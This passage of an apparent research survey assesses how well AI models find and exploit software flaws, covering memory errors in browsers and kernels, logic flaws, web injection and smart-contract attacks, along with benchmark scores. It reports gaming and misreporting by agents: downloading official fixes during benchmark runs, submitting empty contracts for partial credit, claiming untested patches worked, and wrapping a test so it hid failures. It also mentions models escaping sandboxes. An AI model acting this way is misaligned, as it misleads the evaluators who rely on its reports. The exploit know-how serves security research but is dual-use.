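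Memory errors in systems code are too broad a category for a single score. All three targets are systems code, and most of their flaws are memory errors, yet GPT-5.5 does far better on the kernel than on the browser engines. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how an input reaches the flaw. A program uses kernel services through a fixed list of calls, so the agent has to work out which calls to make and in what order. A JavaScript engine also contains a compiler, which rewrites frequently used code to make it faster. Many of the engine's flaws appear only after a script has brought the compiler and the engine's memory into a particular state, which the agent can influence only indirectly.

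Later models have scored higher overall. In June OpenAI reported 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 63.1% for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 score is almost five points above the one in the benchmark's own paper, so differences of a few points may reflect the set-up. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 71.2% for a single agent and 74.3% for several working together.

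Internet access can inflate such scores by much more. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux flaws in earlier runs with a connection, against 106 in the final offline runs. Logs from the earlier runs show agents downloading the official fix for the flaw they were supposed to find. Lee and colleagues also changed the grading between the two sets of runs, so internet access does not explain the whole difference of 16.

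### From open-source libraries to browsers

Benchmarks use known flaws, and substantial evidence of models finding new ones dates from February 2026, when Carlini and colleagues reported more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, found with Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model a simulated computer with the latest version of each project, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) described some flaws that could crash a system and others that could corrupt memory. Several of the projects had been fuzzed for years. After the discovery, people still did much of the work. Anthropic's researchers checked each of the first flaws and wrote the patches by hand, then hired outside experts as the numbers grew.

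Mozilla fixed about 20 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It credits roughly two-thirds of these findings to Claude, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale*. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) adds that Firefox 150, released on 21 April, contained 271 fixes for flaws found by Claude Mythos, after about two months of work by more than 100 developers. Those fixes are 64% of the April total, which is consistent with the two-thirds figure. These totals cover all types of security bugs, not only memory errors.

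Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them. Anthropic asked the model to turn the bugs it had reported to Mozilla into attacks that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits.

By October the picture was quite different. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), the company described five attacks that an unreleased research model had built against browsers and operating systems. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux as the targets, all since repaired. The Chrome attack combined four flaws:

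- memory corruption in V8
- an escape from the barrier that is meant to contain such corruption
- a race condition, meaning an error that depends on the timing of two operations, which exposed memory the code should not have been able to read
- a use after free that let the attack run code outside the browser's protections

Anthropic also reported 62 Chrome flaws of high or critical severity, including 13 ways out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Google had fixed all 62 by the release of Chrome 156 on 20 October. Its release notes credit Anthropic and Claude for some of them, so Anthropic is not the only source for those findings. By November Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) relays the company's statement that the new model finds vulnerabilities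 better than its predecessor.

Smaller projects have had similar experiences. The programmer pancake maintains radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, and signed it up for a free scanning service that Anthropic announced in October. Two weeks later 372 reports arrived, with test inputs, crash logs and explanations. Pancake, who maintains more than a million lines of code largely alone and as a hobby, tested the reports and found no false positives.

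The largest reported number is harder to interpret. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest security models, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. That total is not a count of memory errors either. Groß counted a V8 bug only if a developer had fixed it, and by that standard the public part of Glasswing's record looks much smaller. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 fixed flaws out of thousands reported. Developers have yet to confirm most of these findings by repairing the code, though a slow repair does not make a report false, and one batch can overwhelm a maintainer, as happened with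 radare2.

### What models miss

The radare2 reports are also evidence of how much a model can overlook. Earlier in the year, the maintainer had early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, and fixed every bug it found. Claude Mythos then found hundreds more. Some may have been in newer code, and Mythos may be the stronger model, but fixing everything one model found clearly did not leave the code free of bugs.

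Models also differ in which flaws they find. Of 104 flaws in SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29, but only 20 were solved by both, so together they solved 55. On V8, adding Claude's results to GPT-5.5's raised the total only from 49 to 51, so a second model does not always help much.

In the failed attempts that Shi and colleagues examined, agents often found the right region of code but could not trace the path from the input to the error. Some lacked specialist knowledge, for example of cryptography or of how software imitates a processor. Others filled their working memory with long files, or gave up after a few wrong guesses. Repeating a failed attempt rarely worked, because the agent tended to make similar mistakes. Giving a fresh agent a summary of what had gone wrong raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. This qualifies OpenSSF's advice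 to run AI repeatedly, because a new run is more useful if it starts with a summary of what went wrong in the previous one.

On the browser engines, over 95% of the inputs that SEC-bench Pro rejected triggered no memory error. Most ran normally or stopped on an ordinary JavaScript error. An agent that overlooked the flaw gets the same score as one that understood it but failed to trigger it. A human reviewer might have accepted a good written explanation from the second agent, so these benchmarks may understate how many memory errors models can recognise by reading code.

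### False reports and cost

Running the program removes most false reports, but someone still has to interpret the crash. GPT-5.5 produced crashes for 58 of the V8 tasks, and nine of those crashes did not match the intended flaw. Those nine are errors in a benchmark, but in practice some could be different real bugs. Runs of SEC-bench Pro did uncover two unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google. An agent's claim of success is less reliable than a crash log, and Shi and colleagues saw agents claim that patches worked without ever testing them.

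The cost per solved flaw varies widely between models. On SEC-bench Pro, it was $19.23 for GPT-5.5 and $71.58 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's failed runs used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, as its successful ones. The freely downloadable models cost the least per attempt but the most per solved flaw. GLM-5, one of these models, solved so few flaws in V8 that each one cost over $450.

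A tight budget can also make a model look weak. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 0.4% of CyberGym-E2E tasks with $1 to spend on each, 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no spending limit. All these costs are for code known to contain a flaw, whereas a team checking ordinary software also pays to search files that have none.

### The part people play

SEC-bench Pro gives the agent the files to examine and the type of flaw they contain. CyberGym-E2E provides less information but still reveals that the project contains a memory error. The owners of its projects had also signed up for continuous fuzzing, so the projects come with a working build and a ready-made entry point for test inputs. A company using an agent to examine its own untested C code would have to supply both or let the agent build them.

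People also choose the targets in real-world use. Carlini and colleagues picked open-source projects and memory corruption. Google directs BigSleep to new changes in V8. For the October attacks, Anthropic says the model needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News notes that the company does not say what people did at each step. The finished attacks show what the model and its operators could achieve together, so they are only a rough guide to what the model could do alone.

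Some researchers think this surrounding work matters about as much as the model. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how its author used ordinary commercial models in a purpose-built workflow to replicate discoveries that Anthropic had presented as the work of a restricted model. One of the headline discoveries was a memory error in OpenBSD dating from 1998. The replication is impressive but not quite equivalent, since anyone who repeats a published discovery already knows which project to search. The radare2 maintainer similarly gives some credit to a prompt written with another AI model and a good deal to Anthropic's private system for building the program, running it and checking each finding.

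## Logic flaws in systems software

Logic flaws in database engines and kernels occur in the same kind of code as memory errors but don't cause crashes. Testing models on these flaws can therefore show whether models succeed with memory errors because the code is low-level or because a crash can confirm each guess.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's December 2026 experiment, in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic flaws. Pogorelec reports that nine were in SQLite, eight in the PNG library image-png, three in the compression library zstd and one in Brotli, another compression library. All 21 became public between 2016 and 2026. The model searched the unrepaired code using four methods. In the informed trials, the researchers told it which rule the code broke, and in the blind trials it had to identify the rule itself. They ran each method three times per flaw and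 counted the flaw as found if any run succeeded.

Without crashes to go by, the researchers graded the answers by running the model's inputs on both the old and the repaired version of the program. If the output or return value differed, the input had triggered the flaw. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, which the researchers scored only after the run had ended.

This grading requires the repaired version, which nobody has when searching for a new flaw. It also measures recall, not precision, because a model that submits 999 useless inputs and one good one gets full credit. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the rule, but a few successes in 1,000 attempts could be luck.

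### Four ways to search without a crash

Suppose a database keeps a sorted index of prices so that it can find cheap items without reading the whole table. The index must always match the table. But when a shop changes an item's price to zero, the code wrongly treats zero as "no price" and leaves the old entry in the index. A search for free items then misses that item.

In agentic code review, the agent reads the code, infers what rule the code should follow, and looks for a place that breaks it. Here it would infer that the index has to match the table, read the function that changes prices, and find that the function stops early when the new price is zero. It would then demonstrate the problem with an input that adds an item for €5, changes its price to zero, and searches for free items.

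In an informal correctness proof, the model takes a rule and tries to show that the code always follows it. It might show that the index still matches the table after someone adds an item, deletes one, or changes a price to any positive number, but be unable to show this for a price of zero, which is then the suspected flaw. The proof is informal because it is written as ordinary reasoning and no program checks it. Because the proof has to cover every case, the model is less likely to skip a harmless-looking line than it would be in a review.

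Symbolic execution replaces a specific value, in this case the new price, with an unknown, p. The tool follows both outcomes wherever the code tests p and records what must be true of p on each path. A solver then looks for a value of p that breaks the rule, in this case zero. This method can find one bad value among billions, but the number of paths may double at each test, so 20 tests can produce about a million paths. In Anthropic's version, the language model operated the tool.

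For fuzzing, the model writes a check, such as one that compares the index with the table after every operation, and the fuzzer then generates large numbers of operations. Fuzzers usually try zero early, so they would probably catch this flaw, but they would be much less likely to trigger a flaw that required three unusual settings at once.

| Method, with Claude Mythos 5 | Told the broken rule | Not told |
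|---|---:|---:|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Agentic code review | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with model-written checks | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Crediting symbolic execution with all 13 flaws would overstate its contribution, because the model found them while reading the source code and the symbolic engine confirmed only two. The two methods that worked well both consist mainly of reading code and reasoning about it.

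Fuzzing can do better than this with a different setup. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that CODE-AUGUR, the system that caught the satellite overflow in GPSD, found 34% to 370% more bugs on two benchmarks than leading agent systems, including the winner of a US government competition in automated bug-finding. Its fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to breaking an inferred rule. This suits a limit on the number of satellites, because an input with 60 satellites is closer to breaking a limit of 64 than an input with 10. Bugs that make a query return the wrong rows often have no such near misses, which may be why fuzzing did so badly on Anthropic's set.

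Fuzzers can also find logic flaws when testers have a second source of correct answers. To test a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, testers can translate the same program in two ways and compare the results. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a successful fuzzer for miscompiles, in which the compiler turns a correct program into one that does the wrong thing. A model wrote the whole fuzzer, and the author never looked at the code. After each discovery, the model changed the fuzzer to stop it from finding the same bug again, then reduced the failing program to a small example, which often took an hour or more.

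### Knowing the rule and seeing it broken

In code review, the model missed ten flaws in the blind trials but only one in the informed trials, so it found at least nine of the ten when given the hint. Once it was told which rule to check, it could nearly always detect the violation.

However, the hint gave the model both the rule and an indication of where to concentrate. SQLite has well over 100,000 lines of code and must follow thousands of small rules. In a blind trial, the model might have been able to infer the right rule but never examined the function that broke it. It may therefore have missed some of the nine recovered flaws because it didn't infer the rule, and others because it didn't look in the right place. A trial that gave the model the faulty function but not the rule would separate these two causes.

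Even so, the results count against the strongest form of the oracle argument, that models perform poorly wherever nothing crashes. Mythos 5 found about half of the flaws blind and nearly all of them with the hint. The fuzzing result is even harder to reconcile with that argument. In the informed trials the model had the rule and could write an automatic check for it, yet fuzzing found one flaw, and a check is of little use if no input reaches the faulty behaviour.

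The study had no matching set of memory errors, so it cannot show how much a crash would have helped. It also does not weaken the oracle argument for confirming flaws, because the researchers graded the inputs using a repaired version of the software, which people searching for unknown flaws do not have.

Proofs did best in the informed trials and review did best in the blind ones. This may be because a proof takes a lot of work on a single rule. That is efficient if the rule is the broken one, but a model that has to guess which rule is broken may spend most of its time proving rules that hold. The differences were only one flaw in the informed trials and three in the blind trials, so chance could also explain them.

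### Newer models need less help

The researchers also tried nine models on blind code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov (2026) adds in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that Claude Opus 5.5 found 13. Without being told any rule, Mythos 5.2 therefore did better than Mythos 5 had and came much closer to the 20 flaws that Mythos 5 found with the hint.

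A test with 21 flaws is large enough to establish a rise from 1 to 15, but too small to rank the best models. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 72% for a score of 11 out of 21, and about 50% to 86% for 15 out of 21. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because 17 of the flaws come from two projects, and a model that is good at analyzing SQLite could find several at once. The scores also combine three runs, so a single run will probably find fewer flaws.

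Descriptions of the flaws may also have been in newer models' training data. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 flaws without showing it the code, and Antipov reports that newer models can recall some of them. Recall must explain part of the scores, but probably not the larger part. If Mythos 5 had just been recalling the flaws, it would not have needed the hint to go from finding 11 to finding 20.

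Across all models and methods, the searches of these old versions also found 316 distinct bugs outside the set of 21, which is better evidence that the models weren't relying on memory. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, so at least 60% are real, though some of those 189 could also have been in the training data. Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

A database company's experience fits the same timeline. Felsing (2026) writes in *Finding Bugs using LLMs* that Materialize has had success with coding agents since February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. A script selects one part of the existing code or one proposed change at a time, and a fresh agent examines it. Dividing the work this way makes it easier to decide where to look. Materialize searches for all kinds of bugs, however, not just logic flaws.

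### New flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust

Anthropic also searched current software for flaws. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that code review found one in macOS and another in Caliptra, an open-source security module for chips. The proof method produced the results for Linux and Rust.

The macOS flaw was in a helper program that runs with full control of the computer and supports Finder, the Mac's file manager. According to Antipov, any local user could use it to change the owner of system files and gain the same control. Apple has fixed the flaw, which it attributed to a race condition. Newer hardware protections for memory would not have stopped an attack, because the flaw does not involve memory corruption.

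This is essentially broken access control, which models can't find according to the popular claim, but in an operating system instead of a web application. A model could guess the rule, since hardly any system would let an ordinary user take over its files. The Caliptra flaw broke a similarly obvious rule. The module checks a chip's firmware before the chip loads it, but an attacker could replace the firmware after the check and before the chip loaded it. The developers have fixed this flaw too.

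The Linux results concern eBPF, a feature that lets users run small programs inside the kernel, for example to monitor network traffic. A bad program there could damage the whole system, so a component called the verifier checks each program first and must reject any that could access memory improperly. Claude found more than a hundred ways the verifier failed to guarantee this.

One of them, present since 2020, involved a pointer, a 64-bit number giving a location in memory. The verifier had correctly determined that the pointer could not be zero, but it wrongly applied that fact to a comparison that looked at only 32 of the 64 bits. Part of a nonzero number can be zero, like the last three digits of 5,000. The verifier's analysis of what the program could do was therefore wrong, and it allowed a dangerous memory read that a local user could exploit to gain higher privileges.

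Kernel developers received all of Anthropic's reports and have been publishing fixes. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) describes a large batch of verifier fixes from early September, including one for 32-bit comparisons. It warns that programs from unprivileged users could have crashed the kernel or gained privileges. The batch is good evidence that such flaws are real and serious, but it does not show how many of Anthropic's more than 100 findings are exploitable.

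Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains that such a language refuses to compile programs that could break a universal rule, so the rule holds for every program the compiler accepts. Programmers can opt out by marking code as "unsafe". Claude found several dozen cases in which the compiler accepted unmarked code that broke the rule.

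Faisal describes a five-line example program that takes a reference to a value in a nested array but releases the inner array while still working out the value's position. The compiler does not detect this, so the reference points to freed memory. Volunteers traced the fault to a version from April 2019, and the report was still open on 3 December. Anthropic calls these findings bugs rather than vulnerabilities in the traditional sense, because they could cause harm only if someone wrote the odd code.

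When the verifier or the compiler makes such a mistake, it accepts a program that it should have rejected, without crashing. But the developers of both have publicly stated an unusually clear rule that no accepted program may misuse memory. This makes a suspected flaw easy to confirm, because a tester can run the accepted program and check whether it breaks the rule. When testers ran the five-line program under Miri, a tool that detects memory errors in Rust, Miri reported a use after free, which shows that an ordinary memory-error test can expose the compiler's logic flaw.

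The Linux and Rust findings are therefore strong evidence that models can reason about intricate low-level code, but only weak evidence that they can work out unwritten rules. Rust's maintainers already had about 178 similar issues open, so the compiler was a promising place to search.

People still had to check the results. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and gave the example to Rust developers before filing it. He has held back other candidates until someone can check them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

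### Proving the absence of crashes

In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude for formal verification, in which a computer program checks every step of a mathematical proof about software. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years. Claude wrote them for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, while doing so, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 of the entry points through which fuzzers pass test inputs to libraries in OSS-Fuzz. Each proof shows that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that developers have written into the code). The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They do not cover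 functions that the entry points never reach.

These proofs cover every input within the size limit, whereas a fuzzer can try billions of inputs and still miss one that causes a crash. But the proofs show only that the program doesn't crash, not that it works correctly. The database that loses track of free items could pass because it exits normally, and so could an image library that turned every photograph into a blank square.

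Claude could do this at such a scale largely because of the type of rule involved. "This program never crashes" means the same thing for all 239 entry points, so nobody had to write a separate description of what each library should do. Hellerstein's example of a rule specific to one program is that a voting program lets each voter vote only once, and somebody has to state that rule precisely before it can be proved. Developers can get some such rules proved by writing them into their code as assertions, because the proofs also rule out failed assertions.

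### Testing rules that the model inferred

Property-based testing can check whether a program does what it is meant to do, but it can't prove that the program always will. An ordinary test might check that sorting 2, 10, 5, 4 gives 2, 4, 5, 10. A property-based test states a general rule, that no item in a sorted list may be larger than the next, and a tool generates many lists to look for one whose sorted output breaks the rule.

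Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write the rules in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, the study of Python packages in which the agent inferred that certain random numbers must be positive. The study covered 933 modules in 100 packages. When a test failed, the agent had to decide whether the code or its own test was wrong, and when a test passed, it had to check that the test was meaningful. Maaz and colleagues write that in one run the agent noticed it had wrapped a test in code that hid any failure. After it removed the wrapping, the test exposed a bug.

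Many of the best rules relate one operation to another, so the agent does not need to know the correct answer for any particular input. For example, one function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service splits a collection of data into chunks. The agent tested whether joining the chunks restored the original collection. The test failed because the function kept returning the first chunk, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

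The search cost $5.56 per report. Since 56% of a reviewed sample of 50 reports were valid, that comes to $9.93 per valid bug, not counting the time people spent checking. The checking was also difficult. Two of the researchers judged the sample separately, and their agreement score before discussion was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even with the code and a failing test, they often disagreed about whether the behaviour was a bug or worth reporting. For a memory error, a crash report would have settled most such disputes.

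The researchers sent maintainers five particularly interesting bugs and four patches, three of which were merged. One of the five was the rejected report about the date of Easter. The researchers had already instructed the agent to test only properties explicitly claimed in the code, so a stricter prompt alone would probably not have prevented that error.

The agent made a similar mistake with LookupDict, part of a popular Python library for sending web requests. LookupDict builds on Python's dictionary type, the standard structure for looking up values, and its name suggests that it is a dictionary. The agent reasonably tested whether it behaved like one, found that it did not, and mistook this for a bug. Someone had raised the same complaint on GitHub in 2022, and a maintainer had replied that LookupDict was never meant to work that way. The agent made the mistake even though this reply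 was public and it had internet access.

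## Injection flaws and smart contracts

Some application flaws are as easy to confirm as a memory error. Testers can automatically check for most injection flaws and for flaws that let someone take money out of a smart contract. If models do well on both, application code itself is not what limits them.

### Tracing text to a dangerous call

An agent can look for injection flaws by starting where a program runs database queries or system commands. Programs do this in a limited number of places, and a keyword search finds most of them. In the shop whose search page pastes the customer's text into a query, the agent finds the line that runs the query, sees that part of the query is a variable, and traces the variable back to its source. If the value came from the search box and nothing along the way made it safe, the agent has probably found a flaw. The path from the search box to the query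 may cross several files, but the agent can ignore the rest of the shop's code and doesn't need to know who the customers are or what they may see.

Testers confirm an injection flaw with a harmless marker. For example, a tester might enter text that tells the database to multiply 123 by 456. If 56,088 appears in the reply, the database ran the text as an instruction. For a flaw that puts scripts into a page, an automated browser can open the page and record whether the script ran. When the reply reveals nothing, the tester can enter text that tells the server to contact an address the tester controls. If a request, called a callback, arrives there, the server acted on the input. If none arrives, the flaw may still exist, because a firewall may have blocked the request.

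### XBOW's bug-bounty record

XBOW sells an AI system that tests running web applications. The company entered it on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. The system worked without source code. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* claims first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard, and in August XBOW (2025) claimed first place worldwide. The company also published the outcomes of its nearly 1,060 reports:

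| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The organisations decided most of these outcomes, but the counts come from XBOW. Of the 886 reports with a decision, 433 (49%) were accepted as new flaws. Including duplicates, which are probably real because somebody else had reported the same flaw, brings the total to 641 (72%). These figures contradict the same post's claim that programme owners confirmed every submission. The other 28% were not all false alarms, since XBOW says many "informative" reports fell under exclusions in an organisation's rules. Its security team also reviewed reports before sending them, so the figures don't measure the system's precision on its own.

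XBOW lists the kinds of flaw it found but not how many of each. The list includes database injection, script injection, remote code execution, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, credits XBOW in three records that cover database injection, script injection and request forgery. XBOW's list omits missing permission checks and business-logic flaws, though it ends with "and more". The company says it focused on specific classes of flaw, so it may not have looked for these.

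That focus fits how XBOW confirms its findings. It builds automatic checks, such as the browser that tests whether a script ran, though it sometimes uses a language model as the checker. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who leads the work at XBOW, giving reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He was speaking about 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at judging reports.

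### CVE-Bench and BountyBench

*CVE-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents can exploit 40 known flaws in running web applications, all with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. In March 2025, agents exploited at most 10% of the flaws when they had to find them themselves and 12.5% when they received a description. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published scores, lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

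The 90% needs some caution because it comes from the first version of the benchmark, and the test appears to have used only 34 of the 40 tasks. If the model had failed the other six, it would still have scored about 77%. More seriously, a later audit found problems with how the first version judged success. Its maintainers have since corrected it and no longer count uploading an arbitrary file as a success unless the agent can also run code. Scores on the corrected version could be lower, but a rise this large on live web applications is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't handle the application layer.

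*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 40 flaws from 25 systems, each of which had earned its finder between $10 and $30,485. The flaws extend well beyond injection, covering nine of the ten categories in OWASP's list of top web risks. When told which flaw to exploit, the agents succeeded on 32.5% to 67.5% of them. The best repair score was 90%. These results date from May 2025 and are weak evidence about current models. Neither benchmark's headline score separates injection from other flaws, so the evidence for injection is weaker than the evidence for web applications in general.

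### Programs that hold money

Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and pay out money without anyone approving the payments. Many contracts are permanent once published. Testers can copy the blockchain as it stood at a particular moment and try an attack on their own computer without affecting real money.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 real attacks by cause. Accounting errors made up 32%. Another 23% were price manipulation, in which an attacker briefly distorts a market price that the contract relies on. Access control accounted for 18% and unchecked input for 17%. The remaining 9% were reentrancy flaws, in which a contract pays someone before updating its records and the recipient's program requests the money again in the meantime.

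Most of these attacks broke a rule about who should receive how much, though the exact share depends on how the attacks are classified. "Accounting errors", for example, includes wrong fee formulas, which are business-rule flaws, but also numbers too large for the space allotted to them, which would be an error in any program. Pattern-matching tools do badly on such flaws. In *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026), the popular scanner Slither had an average F1 score of 4% and could not detect price manipulation or precision errors. A system built on language models had a recall of 81% and a precision of 66%.

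Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A contract pools its customers' coins and gives them shares in the pool. It holds 25 coins and has issued 10 shares, so each share is worth 2.5 coins. A new customer deposits 1 coin, which should buy 0.4 of a share, but the contract issues only whole shares and rounds up. The customer now has one of 11 shares in a pool of 26 coins, and cashes it in at once:

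26 / 11 ≈ 2.36 coins

The customer has gained 1.36 coins at the expense of everyone else in the pool. The contract should have rounded down. But it should round up when it calculates how many shares to take from a customer who requests a certain number of coins, so a scanner can't simply flag one direction as wrong. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding-direction error to steal over $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading digital currencies.

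### Profit as an oracle

An automatic test can catch this flaw without any information about rounding by comparing the attacker's balance before and after the attack. The test does not need the contract's own pricing rule because it applies a rule that suits almost any contract, that a stranger should not be able to end up with more money than they started with. This makes it the closest equivalent in application code to AddressSanitizer, the general test for memory errors.

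The test misses flaws that let someone freeze or destroy other people's money without gaining anything. It can also wrongly count ordinary trading as an attack, because anyone is allowed to profit from a price difference between two exchanges. And it has to measure actual money. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit for an attack script that merely compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty contracts.

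Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets the contract's source code, a private copy of the blockchain and a million units of the blockchain's currency, and has an hour to exploit the contract. It succeeds if its balance ends at least 0.1 units higher, a threshold meant to exclude tiny trading profits. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 contracts (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its training data ended.

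*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the stronger Claude Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 contracts in an updated set. The attacks on these contracts became public after the training data of every tested model ended. With only 12 contracts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to about 74%. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next model, but dollar totals depend heavily on a few high-value contracts. In the earlier study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money from recent attacks.

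All these contracts were known to contain a flaw. Xiao and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and both models produced working attacks on two of them. In one, a function meant only to estimate a customer's rewards also credited the rewards each time someone called it. In the other, anyone could name themselves as the recipient of fees if the creator had left that field empty. The second flaw is a missing permission check, and a real attacker exploited it four days later. The attacks were worth $3,694 in total, barely more than the $3,476 it cost to run GPT-5 on all the contracts. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed.

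### Finding flaws without the profit test

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, has separate tasks for finding flaws in smart contracts and exploiting them. In the detection task, the agent reads a project's code and writes a report, which another model compares with the flaws that human auditors found. In the exploitation task, the agent must drain money from contracts on a test blockchain. In OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, up from 33.3% for GPT-5. Agents did best on exploitation. OpenAI links this to the task's explicit goal, since agents can keep trying until the money is gone. In the detection task, they sometimes stopped after finding one flaw.

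Detection scores have since risen a good deal. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, tested newer models on 120 flaws from 40 audits, with and without access to 83 written guides to auditing:

| Model | Recall | Recall with guides | Precision | Precision with guides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 80.8% | 28.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% | 53.3% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
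| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.2% | 41.7% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.0% | 34.2% | 12.1% | 13.0% |

GPT-5.5 opened guides in all 40 audits and found 18 more flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened one, so its two extra flaws are probably due to chance. Written knowledge therefore seems to have helped GPT-5.5 considerably, even without a profit test to confirm its guesses. The precision figures are probably too low, because every flaw the auditors didn't list counts as a false alarm. The answer key also has errors. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found four high-severity entries that it says nobody could exploit.

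These results count against the view that models can find broken business rules only when an automatic test confirms them. However, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that about 36 of the 40 projects predate August 2025, so models may have seen the audit reports in training. They therefore collected 22 attacks that happened after every model they tested was released. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade.

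Five agents tried to exploit the same 22 contracts, with up to six hours per contract, and none made a profit in any of the 110 attempts. Weak models can't be the whole reason, because the older Claude Opus 4.5 had exploited most of the recent contracts in SCONE-bench. But SCONE-bench gave agents eight attempts, starting money, details of the contract's holdings and a tool for planning trades. Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. The profit test was the same in principle, but it couldn't help an agent that never got close to a working attack.

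The test helps a lot once an agent gets close. Huang, Jiang and colleagues saw agents spend many steps earning nothing, succeed with a small trial payment, and then take most of the available money within a few more steps.

Information about the flaw also helps agents exploit it. Peng, Wu and Zhou cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints from people raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The agent had the profit test both with and without hints, so the hints explain the increase. As with the logic flaws in SQLite, a hint may give the model a place to look as well as a rule to check.

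### Short, public and self-contained

Contracts differ from most web applications in ways that could explain these results without the profit test. For example, their owners usually publish the source code. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when the source isn't published. The agents received only a contract's address and had to explain the full cause of a past attack. The results below cover 341 contracts.

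| Set-up | GLM 5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source code public | 32.0% | 28.2% | 14.4% |
| Source code withheld | 13.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Source code public, contract split across addresses | 12.9% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

In every set-up the agents could run transactions on a private copy of the blockchain to check for a profit, but withholding the source code still cut their scores by about half or more. Splitting the contract lowered scores at least as much, even with the source code public, because the agent had to work out which pieces belonged together. In one case GPT-5.5 mistook a constant for the address of the next piece and soon concluded that there was no flaw. The researchers designed the splits to hinder models, so an ordinary application made of several services might cause less trouble. But the experiment suggests that contracts are easy largely because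 everything is in one place.

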